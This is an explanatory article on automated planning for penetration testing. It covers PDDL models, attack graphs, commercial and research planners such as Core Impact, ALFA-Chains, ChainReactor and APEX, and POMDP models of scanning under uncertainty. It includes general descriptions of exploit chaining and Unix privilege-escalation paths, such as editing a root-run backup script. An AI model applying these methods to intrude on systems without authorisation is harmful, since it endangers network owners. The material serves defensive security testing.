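# Automated planning in cybersecurity: planning penetration tests, and the risk of corrupted inputs

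## How does breaking into a network become a planning problem?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A program that does this is called an automated planner, or planning engine. Planners help control robots and manage city traffic and battery loads. In cybersecurity, they are used for attack planning. Given a description of a computer network, the planner searches for the steps an intruder could take to reach something valuable in it. The network's owner can then close that route before a real intruder finds it.

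The planner's answer can only be as good as the description it is given, so anyone who can alter the description can alter the answer. Vallati and Chrpa (2019) argue in *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* that "planning must become secure itself" when it is used for security.

### Penetration tests

A penetration test, or pentest, is an attack that a system's owner permits, and usually pays for, to learn where the system is weak. Testers act as intruders and use much the same tools. *Automated Attack Planning* (Sarraute, 2013), a thesis from inside a company that sells pentesting software, defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can use to damage a system's security. It defines an exploit as software, or a sequence of commands, that takes advantage of such a flaw, for instance to gain control of a machine.

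One flaw rarely gives an intruder everything. NIST's *penetration testing*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes most tests as a search for combinations of vulnerabilities, on one system or several, that together give more access than any single one would. A public web server may hold nothing worth stealing and still have a connection to a machine that does. Finding such chains takes time. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), puts real attacks at dozens of steps across many machines, which cost human experts hours, days or weeks. For a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, it estimated 20 hours of human work. (A paper from the same AI Security Institute gives 14 hours, so the figure is a loose one.)

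Large networks are also too large for a few people to cover. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, and asked each to work for at least ten hours. If the testers had divided the machines evenly and stopped at ten hours, each machine would have got 45 seconds. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, with each tester finding between 3 and 13. Most of the testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. Since only one tester found many of the vulnerabilities, an eleventh tester would very likely have found more.

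Sarraute argues that automation would let an organisation test regularly and systematically without "a prohibitive amount of human labor". This first requires a way to state the problem to a program.

### A small network

In a small example, an attacker on the internet (I) targets a company with three machines: a web server (W) that anyone can reach, a workstation (A), and a database (D) that holds the customer records. Four hops are possible, and each has a cost, which may stand for minutes of the attacker's work.

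| Hop | Cost |
|---|---|
| I to W | 10 |
| W to A | 10 |
| A to D | 10 |
| W to D | 40 |

The attacker wants to reach the database (D). The direct hop from the web server is hard, perhaps because the database accepts very little traffic from it. A person can easily see that the detour through the workstation is easier, at 30 compared with 50. A planner has no built-in knowledge of workstations, so it has to find the detour from a description written in logic.

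### Facts, actions and plans

The simplest common form of such a description goes by the name of STRIPS, after a planner from the Stanford Research Institute. In the version that Torralba (2021), in *Automated Planning Tools for Intelligent Decision Making*, teaches, with the letters changed to keep A and I free for the hosts, a planning task has four parts:

$$\Pi = (F, O, s_0, G)$$

$F$ is a finite set of facts, each true or false at any moment. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, and $s_0$ is the initial state. The goal $G$ is a set of facts that must all be true at the end. $O$ is the set of actions. Each action $a$ has a precondition, the set of facts $pre(a)$, and an effect, which consists of the facts it makes true, $add(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $del(a)$.

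An action is applicable in a state $s$ if its precondition holds there, that is, if $pre(a) \subseteq s$. Taking it leads to the state

$$s' = (s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$$

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $s_0$ to a state containing all of $G$. Each action must be applicable in the state where it is taken. If every action has a cost, the cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no other plan costs less. A task is solvable if it has a plan.

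For the small network, the facts that can change are "the attacker controls I", "the attacker controls W" and so on. Only the first is true in $s_0$. The hop from W to A has "controls W" as its precondition and adds "controls A". It deletes nothing, since an attacker who moves to the workstation still controls the web server.

This is classical planning. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) lists its assumptions as a finite, static world with one actor, no explicit time and no uncertainty. In a penetration test, this means that the attacker knows the whole network beforehand, every exploit works, and no defender reacts. Real intruders have none of these advantages. The assumptions are much less of a problem for the network's owner, who knows most of the network and wants to find out whether a route exists.

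### PDDL's two files

Planners read their tasks in a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its first manual, *PDDL*, as the committee of a planning competition where many programs had to read the same problems. A PDDL task normally comes in two files. The domain model defines the kinds of facts and the actions, with variables in place of particular objects. The problem model lists the objects, initial state and goal of one task.

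In the domain model for the small network, one action is enough:

```
(:action compromise
  :parameters (?s - host ?t - host)
  :precondition (and (compromised ?s)
                     (connected ?s ?t)
                     (has_flaw_x ?t))
  :effect (and (compromised ?t)
               (increase (total-cost) (hop-cost ?s ?t))))
```

This action lets an attacker who controls a source host `?s` gain control of a target `?t` if `?s` is connected to `?t` and `?t` has flaw X. It adds the cost of that hop to the plan's total cost. Flaw X is invented, but the action's structure follows an example from a commercial tool that Hoffmann (2015) reproduces in *Simulated Penetration Testing*. That example names a particular product on a particular version of Windows instead of flaw X.

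The problem model supplies the rest:

```
(:objects i w a d - host)
(:init (compromised i)
       (connected i w) (connected w a)
       (connected a d) (connected w d)
       (has_flaw_x w) (has_flaw_x a) (has_flaw_x d)
       (= (total-cost) 0)
       (= (hop-cost i w) 10) (= (hop-cost w a) 10)
       (= (hop-cost a d) 10) (= (hop-cost w d) 40))
(:goal (compromised d))
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
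```

The division is practical because only the second file changes if the company buys a fourth machine or repairs the flaw on A, and the same domain model works for any other company's network.

Most planners cannot search with variables, so they first ground each action by replacing its variables with every combination of suitable objects. Two variables and four hosts give 4 × 4 = 16 ground actions, including implausible ones such as the database attacking the internet. The planner then discards the actions whose fixed preconditions are false, here those between unconnected hosts, which leaves four. With 8,000 hosts, as in the university network, the same action would have 64 million ground versions before any were discarded. In general, an action with $k$ variables and $n$ objects for each has $n^k$ ground versions. Good planners avoid building most of the useless ones, but grounding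 can still make a task too big before the search begins.

### Searching for the cheapest plan

The plainest reliable method is to keep a list of the states reached so far, with the cost of reaching each, and always to continue from the cheapest. On the small network, with a state written as the set of hosts under the attacker's control, it goes like this:

1. The search starts from {I} at cost 0. Only the hop to W is possible, and it gives {I, W} at cost 10.
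2. From {I, W} there are two ways on. The hop to A gives {I, W, A} at 20, and the hop to D gives {I, W, D} at 50. The second state already contains the goal, but the search cannot stop there while a cheaper state is waiting.
3. From {I, W, A} the hop from A to D gives {I, W, A, D} at 30. Reaching the same state by the hop from W to D would cost 60, so the planner drops that version.
4. The cheapest state on the list is now {I, W, A, D} at 30, and D is in it. The only other one waiting costs 50 already, and no action has a negative cost, so nothing cheaper can turn up.

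The plan is I, W, A, D, at a cost of 30.

A planner can easily search five states, but the number of states doubles with every fact that can be true or false. Three hundred such facts allow about 10^90 states, far too many to search outwards in all directions. Planners therefore use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and search states with low estimates first. One popular way to get an estimate without knowing anything about the subject is to solve an easier version of the task, in which actions never make a fact false. Actions in the small network never do so anyway, so the estimate can be exact: 30 at the start, 20 once the attacker has W, and 10 once the attacker has A.

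Heuristics can steer a planner away from the lowest-cost plan. A planner whose estimate counts steps and ignores costs would favor the route I, W, D, which has two hops instead of three but costs 50. Torralba distinguishes optimal planning, which guarantees a plan with the lowest cost, from satisficing planning, which looks for a plan with as low a cost as possible but without any guarantee. Satisficing planning is often the only option for large tasks. The result can still be useful to a defender, because the route that costs 50 is also a way into the database.

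A heuristic can also lead the search into a dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached. In Vallati and Chrpa's example, a robot has to carry balls from room to room, and an action that makes a ball disappear creates a dead end if the goal requires delivering that ball. The small network has no dead ends because the attacker never loses anything. It would have one if an exploit could permanently crash the database. Removing both hops out of W would make the initial state a dead end and the task unsolvable, which is the result a defender hopes for.

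Hoffmann points out that when every action is a hop from one host to the next and the goal is a single host, optimal planning is the same as finding the shortest path on a map. A route finder would have been enough for the small network. A more general planner is useful when an attack includes other kinds of actions, and the researchers who first applied planners to security had such attacks in mind.

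### From attack graphs to a planner

The first step was a map called an attack graph, which Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States proposed in 1998 in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*. They objected that the scanners of the day went through a checklist on each machine and gave the administrator a list of things to repair, but did not check whether all the conditions for a complete attack were present. The scanners also missed attacks that, linked together, could do more harm than any one of them alone.

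In Phillips and Swiler's graph, each node is a stage of an attack, defined by the machines the intruder has reached, the privileges the intruder holds on them, and what has changed along the way. Each edge is a single action by the attacker or by an unwitting helper, such as a user who opens a malicious program. A program would build the graph from three inputs: templates that break known attacks into small steps, each with its conditions; a configuration file that describes the network; and a profile of the attacker's skills and equipment. Every edge has a weight, which may be a cost, a time or a probability of success, so a short path represents an attack that is cheap, quick or likely to succeed. Phillips and Swiler had limited trust in the weights, so they wanted to find all the paths close to the shortest. They expected these paths as a group to show the weak parts of the network even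 if their ranking was wrong.

Phillips and Swiler's method has all the elements of a planning task, with templates as the domain model and the configuration file as the problem model. A group around Marc Dacier had independently developed something similar, called a "privilege graph". The difficulty was the size of the graph. A stage of an attack can involve any subset of the machines, and Phillips and Swiler thought it impossible to generate a node for every subset even in small systems. A planner searches the same enormous space but builds only the parts it visits.

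In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) used planning to generate attacks by a malicious insider, a legitimate user who can combine hacking with lying to people and moving around the building. They modelled an office in PDDL, including people, rooms, doors and keys as well as hosts, passwords and programs, using 124 kinds of facts and 56 actions. In their example, the insider, Bob, wants to read a secret document. He has a key to a co-worker's office, some malicious software and a program for listening to network traffic. The co-worker, Greg, is careless and somewhat gullible.

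In the experiment, the planner, Hoffmann's Metric-FF, found an attack plan for Bob. The researchers blocked it by changing one or two lines of the model, then ran the planner again. In the first plan, which has 28 steps, Bob listens on the office network until Adam, the administrator, logs in to the document server over an unencrypted connection. Bob then uses Adam's password to change the document's permissions. After the researchers changed the firewall, the planner found a second plan, in which Bob goes into Greg's office and reads the document over Greg's shoulder, an attack no scanner would have listed. They removed Bob's access to the room, and in the third plan a program placed on Greg's machine forwards whatever is on the screen. The planner found seven attacks before Bob had none left, and two more when the researchers made Adam an accomplice.

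These nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and all but one took under two seconds to find. The exception took 4.77 seconds because Metric-FF's fast mode failed to find it. The fast mode keeps moving to states it estimates are closer to the goal, and it can miss a plan that exists. When it fails, Metric-FF switches to a slower, complete search. If that search also finds nothing, there is provably no plan in the model. A defender who stopped after the fast mode failed would have missed this attack.

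Searching was the lesser part of the work, though. Most of the running time went into preparing the ground actions. One action, by which a malicious program passes a document on to another machine, had nine variables, and with only three objects for each that makes 3^9 = 19,683 ground actions. Boddy and colleagues cut it into two smaller actions that must follow one another, with five and six variables, which on the same count makes 243 + 729 = 972. Even after such repairs the numbers rose steeply as they added objects to the office:

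| Objects | Ground actions | Seconds to a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 7,433 | 0.64 |
| 134 | 22,102 | 2.13 |
| 172 | 62,074 | 6.73 |
| 231 | 199,932 | 157.13 |

In the last row, the computer had run out of memory and was swapping data to disk, which accounts for most of the jump.

This was still very fast compared with other programs. Boddy and colleagues cite an attack-graph program from 2002 that took two hours on a network with two servers and an attacker with eight exploits. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because they ran no direct comparison and had adjusted their one model by hand until the fast search worked well on it. The experts who reviewed the model thought its level of detail was right but the office was too small. A realistic office would need a model about ten times as large and plans two to five times as long. The level of detail had been hard to choose. A coarse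 model yields useless plans such as "take over the server, then read the document", while a model of individual network packets would be out of date after the next small change to the network.

Bob's office then became a test for planners in general. The sixth International Planning Competition, in 2008, used it as its Cyber Security domain, one of eleven families of problems. According to the International Planning Competition's *IPC-2008 Domains*, the organisers kept it out of the contest for optimal planners because the problems were so large. The satisficing planners had half an hour and two gigabytes of memory for each of 30 problems, and could earn up to one point per problem, depending on how close their plan came to the best one known. In the results of the International Planning Competition (2008), the overall winner, a planner named LAMA, scored 29.92 out of 30 on this domain. Two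 planners related to Boddy's scored about 22, and four other entrants scored zero. The organisers' baseline planner scored only 4 here, although it had the second-highest total in the whole contest. The low scores are probably due to the size of the problems, but the published results don't include an explanation.

So by 2008 a good general planner could handle an office like Bob's almost perfectly, using only the security knowledge in the two files. Commercial use began in 2010 at the company Core Security, and it dealt with outside hackers instead of offices like Bob's.

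## How does a planner find an attack when the network is fully known?

Core Security's main product, Core Impact, is a penetration testing framework, a program that gathers information about a network and launches real exploits against it. By March 2010 it contained about 700 exploits, and a user needed some expertise to pick the right ones in the right order. In *Attack Planning in the Real World* (2013), Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte describe how the company automated this choice with a planner. They first presented the system in 2010, and Hoffmann advised the company on it.

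### From a scan to an attack

The work begins with a scan, from which the framework records the network's machines, their operating systems, services and open ports, which are numbered entry points for network traffic. A scan often leaves several possibilities for a machine, such as two versions of an operating system. Hoffmann reports that Core Impact then picks the most plausible one, without calculating probabilities, and the planner treats it as a fact. Since the scan doesn't fully show how the machines connect, the system takes extra information about connections as a separate input.

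A translation program then writes the two PDDL files, turning the exploits into the domain model and the scan results into the problem model. An exploit may need a particular edition of Windows with a particular update, a specific type of processor, and a certain service listening on a certain port. The domain model includes all these conditions, because if one were missing, the planner could produce plans that fail on the real network. An exploit that works on several operating systems becomes a separate action for each. Almost 300 of the 700 exploits were remote exploits, which work over a network, and they became about 1,800 actions in a file of up to 28,000 lines.

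The planner tries to keep the total running time of its exploits low, using the average time for each exploit that the company had measured in its own tests. According to Hoffmann, the commercial version combines each exploit's average time and success rate into one number, so the planner treats an unreliable exploit like a slow one.

For the planning itself, Lucangeli Obes and colleagues tried two programs. One was Metric-FF, which had found the attacks in Bob's office, with a change that saved memory. The other was SGPlan, which splits a task into smaller ones and solves each with its own version of Metric-FF. A single hop from one machine to the next can take four steps in the plan:

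1. The attacker's current machine and the target share a network, so they can exchange traffic.
2. The target listens on the port that the exploit needs, so the attacker can open a connection.
3. The exploit installs an agent on the target, a program that lets the attacker control it.
4. The planner marks the target as compromised, and the next hop can start from there.

Pivoting means attacking from a machine the tester has just captured. In one example, the target was four pivots away, and the plan had 19 steps, five of them exploits.

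Finally, the framework carries out the plan against the real network. The plan reaches its goal only if every exploit works, and even well-tested exploits sometimes fail. When an exploit succeeds, the agent it installs is hard evidence that the machine is vulnerable, which a scan alone can't provide. But Hoffmann thinks the main benefit in practice was finding attacks rather than executing them, because the plans showed security staff where to look in a system too large to check by hand.

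### How large a network?

Lucangeli Obes and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Lippmann and Ingols, which found that most attack-graph programs had only handled networks of fewer than 20 machines. To see how far a planner could go, they built larger networks in a simulator and increased one quantity at a time. The slides for their 2010 talk, by Lucángeli Obes and Sarraute (2010), also titled *Attack Planning in the Real World*, give these results, all with 1,600 actions:

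| Test | Machines | Planner | Seconds | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many machines | 450 | SGPlan | 22 | 3.2 GB |
| 20 pivots to the target | 120 | SGPlan | 1.45 | 100 MB |
| Many actions | 200 | SGPlan | 2.75 | 800 MB |
| 100 targets at once | 200 | Metric-FF | 5.5 | 1,075 MB |

The depth of the attack hardly mattered. A plan with 20 pivots has more than 60 steps, but the planner needed no more memory for it than for a short one. The number of actions mattered more. Doubling them from 720 to 1,440 increased SGPlan's running time by 124% and Metric-FF's by 163%. The main constraint was the number of machines. The largest network that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues report had 480 machines and took 25 seconds and just under 4 GB of memory. Both planners were 32-bit programs, which can't use more than 4 GB, so 480 machines was probably close to the limit at the time.

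The simulated networks were also fairly uniform. They had four types of machine, and half of the machines were Windows desktops with the same version and open ports. A real network of that size would be more varied, and planning would probably take longer. The times are for finding a plan that may not be optimal, though Lucangeli Obes and colleagues considered any valid attack satisfactory.

### Five assumptions

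Hoffmann lists five simplifying assumptions in Core Security's model:

1. The attacker knows the network graph, that is, which machines connect to which.
2. The attacker knows the configuration of every machine.
3. The network is static: no action changes a connection or a configuration.
4. The attacker never loses anything already gained.
5. Each action is one hop, from a machine the attacker controls to a new one.

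The first two assumptions give the attacker knowledge that an outsider wouldn't have. *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) therefore classes the model as white-box testing, in which the tester starts with a full description of the system. Even Core Security's own tool doesn't really satisfy the second assumption, because users maintain their own machines and nobody can keep track of every configuration.

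Hoffmann considers the third assumption fairly harmless. An attacker might change a machine's settings so that another exploit will work, but this isn't the most common kind of attack. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues saw avoiding the fourth assumption as an advantage of planning, since PDDL can describe an exploit that crashes its target. But the actions they published never make a fact false, so the assumption still holds in their model.

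The fifth assumption implies the two before it, and it removes most of the difficulty. An exploit's preconditions about operating systems, services and connections concern facts that no action can change. The planner can check them before the search starts, as it did with the connections in the small network, and then drop them from the actions it keeps. Each remaining action says only that an attacker who controls machine $s$ can gain control of machine $t$ at a certain cost. If several exploits make the same hop, only the cheapest matters. Let $c(s,t)$ be its cost, and let $d(t)$ be the lowest total cost of reaching $t$ from the internet. Then

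$$d(I) = 0, \qquad d(t) = \min_{s}\,\bigl(d(s) + c(s,t)\bigr) \text{ for every other machine}$$

For the small network with the web server, workstation and database, this gives 10 for W, 20 for A, and the smaller of 10 + 40 and 20 + 10 for D, which is 30. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding routes on a map, computes these numbers by finalizing the number for the nearest remaining machine at each step. In a network of 480 machines, it needs only 480 numbers, while a search through sets of captured machines, like the one that solved the small network earlier, might have to consider 2^480 sets, or about 3 × 10^144.

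This works because each exploit requires the attacker to gain only one thing first. Suppose the direct hop from W to D also required a password stored on A. The attacker would then need both W, at a cost of 10, and A, at a cost of 20. Adding the two gives 30, but the route to A already goes through W, so the true cost of having both is 20. One number per machine would no longer be enough, and the program would have to track combinations again. Bob's attacks were of this kind because he needed both a password and a machine to use it from.

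### Why the company used a planner anyway

eWeek's *Core Security Penetration Testing Tool Focuses on Critical Assets* (2010) dates the release of a second product, Core Insight Enterprise, to December 13, 2010. Dark Reading's *CORE INSIGHT give customers visibility into their security standings* credits its attack planner with "GPS-like capabilities". Since a GPS device is a route finder, it is fair to ask why the company didn't simply write one.

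One reason is that customers may want to protect more than one machine. In the small network, reaching A costs 20 and reaching D costs 30, but reaching both costs 30, not 50, because the route to D passes through A. Finding the lowest-cost set of hops that reaches several targets is a version of the Steiner tree problem, which has no known fast general method. Hoffmann adds that adopting an existing planner cost less than developing a new program would have, and that the company could later add more general actions without replacing the algorithm.

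The company also built features on top of Metric-FF to find several attacks instead of one, so that a person could compare them. This was sensible because a measure that combines running time with reliability is as rough a guide as Phillips and Swiler's weights.

### Exploits that raise privileges

The 1,800 actions came only from remote exploits. But an intruder who breaks into a web server often gets only the limited rights of the web server program, and then needs a privilege-escalation exploit to gain fuller control of the same machine. *ALFA-Chains* (Tulla, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) plans with both kinds of exploit. Its model has four levels of control over a machine: none, low (like an ordinary user), high (like an administrator) and root (complete control). Each exploit requires a certain level on its target and grants a higher one.

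Most of this still fits on a route map. Hoffmann notes that one can model each level of access to a machine as a separate host, so a privilege escalation becomes a hop from "database server, low" to "database server, root". The exceptions are remote exploits that already require some access to the target, because the attacker then needs a foothold on two machines at once, as in the password problem.

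Tulla and colleagues first tested their method on a network with an attacker, a web server open to the internet, and a database server behind it. They had planted a chain of three exploits that would give the attacker low privileges on the web server, then high privileges on the database server, and finally root access there. The planner found this chain and 12 others that they hadn't known about. They successfully carried out the planted chain and one of the new ones, which differed only in its last exploit, on virtual machines. All the exploits were already public, so the planner had discovered new ways to combine them in this network.

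The planner was K\*, which can return a list of good plans instead of a single one. Its times on larger networks were also short:

| Hosts | Exploits | Seconds to one chain | Seconds to 13 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 83 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 83 | 3.25 | 7.56 |
| 200 | 114 | 3.16 | 26.26 |

Planning time depended heavily on the planner. LAMA, the overall winner of the 2008 competition, took almost 43 minutes on the network with 200 hosts and 83 exploits, because it keeps looking for better plans after finding one. A version that stops at the first plan took 4.48 seconds.

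The chains a planner finds also depend on which exploits it is given. Tulla and colleagues ran the planner once with 1,880 exploits from Metasploit, an open-source framework, and once with 1,903 from Core Security's library. They made each machine in the 20-host network the target in turn. With Metasploit, the planner found 205 chains, including 13 to each of three machines in the part of the network that controls industrial equipment. With Core Security's library, it found 102 chains, none to those three machines. A defender who had used only Core Security's library might have thought the industrial equipment was safe. Hoffmann warns that the absence of an attack in a model doesn't prove that the real network is secure.

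In another test, Tulla and colleagues changed the model so that exploits that normally give high privileges gave only low ones, as if the owner had restricted the rights of every program. The number of chains fell from 13 to 11 in the three-host network and from 13 to 7 in the larger ones. Restricting privileges is therefore worth doing, but it wouldn't have blocked every chain in these networks.

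The times in the table don't include preparing the problem model, which takes considerable work. Someone has to know every connection, the firewall rules and the exact version of each product, and enter them by hand. Each exploit also needs labels for the privileges it requires and grants. Tulla and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write the labels from published descriptions, then checked it on 100 exploits they had labelled themselves. GPT-4o got the required privileges right for 92%, the granted privileges for 75%, and the complete set of labels for 69%. An error in the granted privileges can make the planner produce an attack chain that wouldn't work or miss a real one.

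### Planning inside one machine

An intruder can also need a plan with several steps to take over a single computer. De Pasquale, Grishchenko and colleagues (2024) study this in *ChainReactor* for Unix systems such as Linux. The attacker already has an ordinary account and wants to become root. A program collects facts about the machine, such as its software and who may change which files, and writes a planning problem for each account the attacker could try to take over.

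Many of the steps in these plans are ordinary, permitted actions. De Pasquale and colleagues give a six-step example in which the first three steps establish which files the attacker may run and change. The attacker then opens a text editor and adds commands to a backup script, which run with root's privileges the next time the machine runs the script. The mistake was to let an ordinary account change a script that root runs. Someone who looked only for software flaws would miss it, because the editor and the script both work as intended.

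Grounding can be impractical because a computer has so many files. ChainReactor therefore uses Powerlifted, a "lifted" planner, which keeps the variables in the actions and fills them in as it searches.

De Pasquale and colleagues tested ChainReactor on three practice machines, where it rediscovered the known chains, and on 681 cloud virtual machines. It found previously unreported chains on 16 of the 504 Amazon machines and 4 of the 177 Digital Ocean machines, or about 3% overall. To get a different plan for the same machine, a user can delete a fact that the first plan depends on, such as the presence of a certain editor, and run the planner again. Boddy and colleagues had done much the same with Bob's office.

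### APEX and its phases

*Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents APEX, a system meant to find several attack chains in a single run. Like ChainReactor, it starts with an attacker who has an ordinary account on a Unix machine. APEX uses a small domain model, with 30 kinds of facts and 19 actions, and divides the search into phases.

The opening phase works out what the account can already do. After that, APEX cycles through three phases, taking one action in each:

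1. In the privilege manipulation phase, the attacker changes permissions or ownership.
2. In the effect-dependent phase, the attacker uses something that the previous action has just made true.
3. In the goal-directed phase, the attacker takes an action that achieves the goal or contributes directly to it.

Formally, if $a_{priv}$ is the action from the first phase of the cycle and $\mathit{eff}(a_{priv})$ its effects, the actions available in the second phase are

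$$A_{dep} = \{a \in A \mid pre(a) \cap \mathit{eff}(a_{priv}) \neq \emptyset\}$$

where $A$ is the set of all actions. If the attacker has just made a file writable, APEX considers writing to it and ignores actions that have nothing to do with the change. This reduced the average number of actions it had to list from 952 to 219. The price is that some real attacks may not fit the cycle. If an attack needs two unrelated permission changes in a row, for instance, APEX could miss it.

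Within the phases, APEX chooses actions by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that learns from many partly random trials which choices tend to turn out well. Each trial starts at the initial state and moves through the states explored so far. At each one, the usual rule is to choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average reward of earlier trials that took this action, $n_a$ is the number of those trials, and $N$ is the number of trials that have passed through the state. The first term favors actions that have done well, and the second favors actions that the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$, which Ying and colleagues set to 1.414, determines the balance between them. When the trial reaches the edge of the explored part, it adds a new state and continues from there with up to 15 random actions. APEX then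 calculates a reward and uses it to update the averages along the way. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points, with up to 10 more for a short chain and a smaller bonus for using varied actions.

At each new state, a modified version of the planner Powerlifted lists the actions of the current phase whose preconditions hold, and the tree search chooses among them. A run ends after 8,000 trials or 30 minutes.

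Ying and colleagues compared APEX with its two components, the Powerlifted planner and tree search, on 30 artificial problems with between 500 and 3,000 objects each. APEX solved 28 problems, Powerlifted alone solved 17, and tree search alone solved 2. Tree search alone spent 91% of its time listing possible actions. Powerlifted was faster than APEX on average, at 650 seconds compared with 800, but its average may cover only the problems it solved. On the largest problems, APEX succeeded 60% of the time and the other two never succeeded.

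They then ran APEX on 291 virtual machines in the cloud, 175 from Amazon and 116 from Alibaba, without changing how the machines were set up. It found a way to become root on 27 of them, and nine of the chains were previously unreported. Each machine took 19.4 minutes on average, including 3.1 minutes to collect the facts. In one case, the ordinary account belonged to a group that could manage containers, which are isolated environments for running software, and could also change a file that controlled what the machine ran as root when it started. Together, the two permissions gave the account full control.

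On 50 of these machines, Ying and colleagues also ran their own reproduction of ChainReactor:

| | ChainReactor | APEX |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with at least one chain | 2 | 6 |
| Chains in total | 2 | 14 |
| Average minutes of planning | 25.1 | 14.4 |

ChainReactor stops at its first plan, so it was bound to find fewer chains than APEX. APEX also did better on the number of machines, which is a fairer comparison, but six machines are too few to say by how much.

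APEX doesn't carry out the chains it finds, but Ying and colleagues manually checked all 12 it found on five practice machines, and all were feasible. The model leaves out attacks on the core of the operating system and whether a step would set off an alarm.

ChainReactor and APEX also depend on someone knowing what an attacker can do with each program and flaw. For ordinary programs, APEX uses GTFOBins, a public list of Unix programs that attackers can misuse. For known vulnerabilities, Ying and colleagues worked out the effects by hand, and they admit that this can't keep up with new ones. According to *CVE2AP* (2026), most work on attack planning with PDDL assumes that people write the models manually.

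The assumption that the attacker knows the *machine*, however, is much more realistic here than in the network models. APEX collects its facts from an ordinary account, so an intruder with the same account could learn them in a few minutes. An outsider attacking a network like Core Security's would have to guess most of the facts in the problem model.

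## What changes when the attacker does not know the network?

An outsider has to scan machines, and some of their exploits will fail. The plan that cost 30 in the small network includes no scans and no failures. It shows the owner that a route to the database exists, but a real intruder's attack would probably cost more than 30, and the intruder might never find the route. In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning*, Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2018) warn that planners that produce such plans can report weaknesses that real attackers are unlikely to discover. According to Hoffmann, people at Core Security thought the ideal tool would report the same attacks that a real attacker would try.

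The owner's knowledge has gaps too. The connections in a network rarely change, but the configurations of its machines change more often. One solution is to scan everything first and then plan with exploits alone, as Core Security's product did. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, object that this takes a lot of time, generates a lot of network traffic and still leaves some uncertainty. For example, a scan may show that a machine runs Windows XP, but not which security update it has. They wanted a planner that would scan only when the result could help it choose the next exploit.

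### Beliefs about a hidden configuration

Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has seven parts:

$$(S, A, \Omega, T, O, r, b_0)$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions, and $\Omega$ the set of observations. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of then observing $o$. The reward $r$ is positive for gains and negative for costs. The attacker never sees the state directly, and has only a belief state $b$, which gives each state a probability. The initial belief is $b_0$. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the attacker has a new belief:

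$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In a penetration test, a state consists of the configuration of every machine and a record of which machines the attacker controls. A scan changes nothing and returns an observation. An exploit succeeds if the target has the right configuration and otherwise fails. The actions therefore involve no chance, and all the uncertainty is in the initial belief $b_0$. The attacker can update this belief simply by ruling out every configuration that conflicts with the observation and scaling up the probabilities of the rest.

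Sarraute and colleagues give an example with a machine that runs either Windows Server 2003 or Windows XP. On either system, the port that the exploit needs may be closed. If it is open, there may be no suitable service behind it, a service without the flaw, or a service with the flaw. That makes eight configurations, which start with a probability of 1/8 each. A single action then has these results:

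| Action | Observation | Configurations left | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the operating system | Windows XP | 4 | 1/4 |
| Scan the port | Open | 6 | 1/6 |
| Scan the port | Closed | 2 | 1/2 |
| Exploit for Server 2003 | Failure | 7 | 1/7 |
| Exploit for Server 2003 | Success | 1 | 1 |

A failed exploit also provides a little information in this case, but repeating it would provide none because the configuration stays the same.

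### When is a scan worth its price?

A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that gives the next action for every belief. Suppose a host runs version 1 of a program with probability 0.6 and version 2 with probability 0.4. Each version needs its own exploit, and each exploit costs 10. A scan that always identifies the version costs 2. The lowest expected cost of capturing the host from belief $b$ is

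$$V(b) = \min_{a}\Bigl(c(a) + \sum_{o}\Pr(o \mid a, b)\,V(b_{a,o})\Bigr)$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of action $a$ and $b_{a,o}$ is the belief after observing $o$. Once the host is captured, the remaining cost is zero. The attacker has three possible first actions:

- Exploit 1 costs 10, and in 40% of cases the attacker then needs exploit 2 as well. The expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 14.
- Exploit 2 costs 10, and in 60% of cases the attacker then needs exploit 1. The expected cost is 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16.
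- The scan costs 2, and the attacker then needs only the right exploit. The expected cost is 2 + 10 = 12.

The scan is the best choice here, and would remain so at any cost below 4, the expected cost of the wasted exploit. If version 1 had a probability of 0.9, the scan would save only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average, which is less than its own cost of 2, so the attacker should try exploit 1 without scanning.

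Sarraute and colleagues used a POMDP solver to produce policies that follow the same logic. In one test, the attacker had four exploits, two of which attacked web servers through the same port, one on Windows and one on Linux. Windows was the more likely system. The policy first scanned that port and, if it was open, went straight to the Windows exploit, because detecting the operating system would have taken more time than it was worth. The policy scanned the ports for the other two exploits only if both web server exploits had failed.

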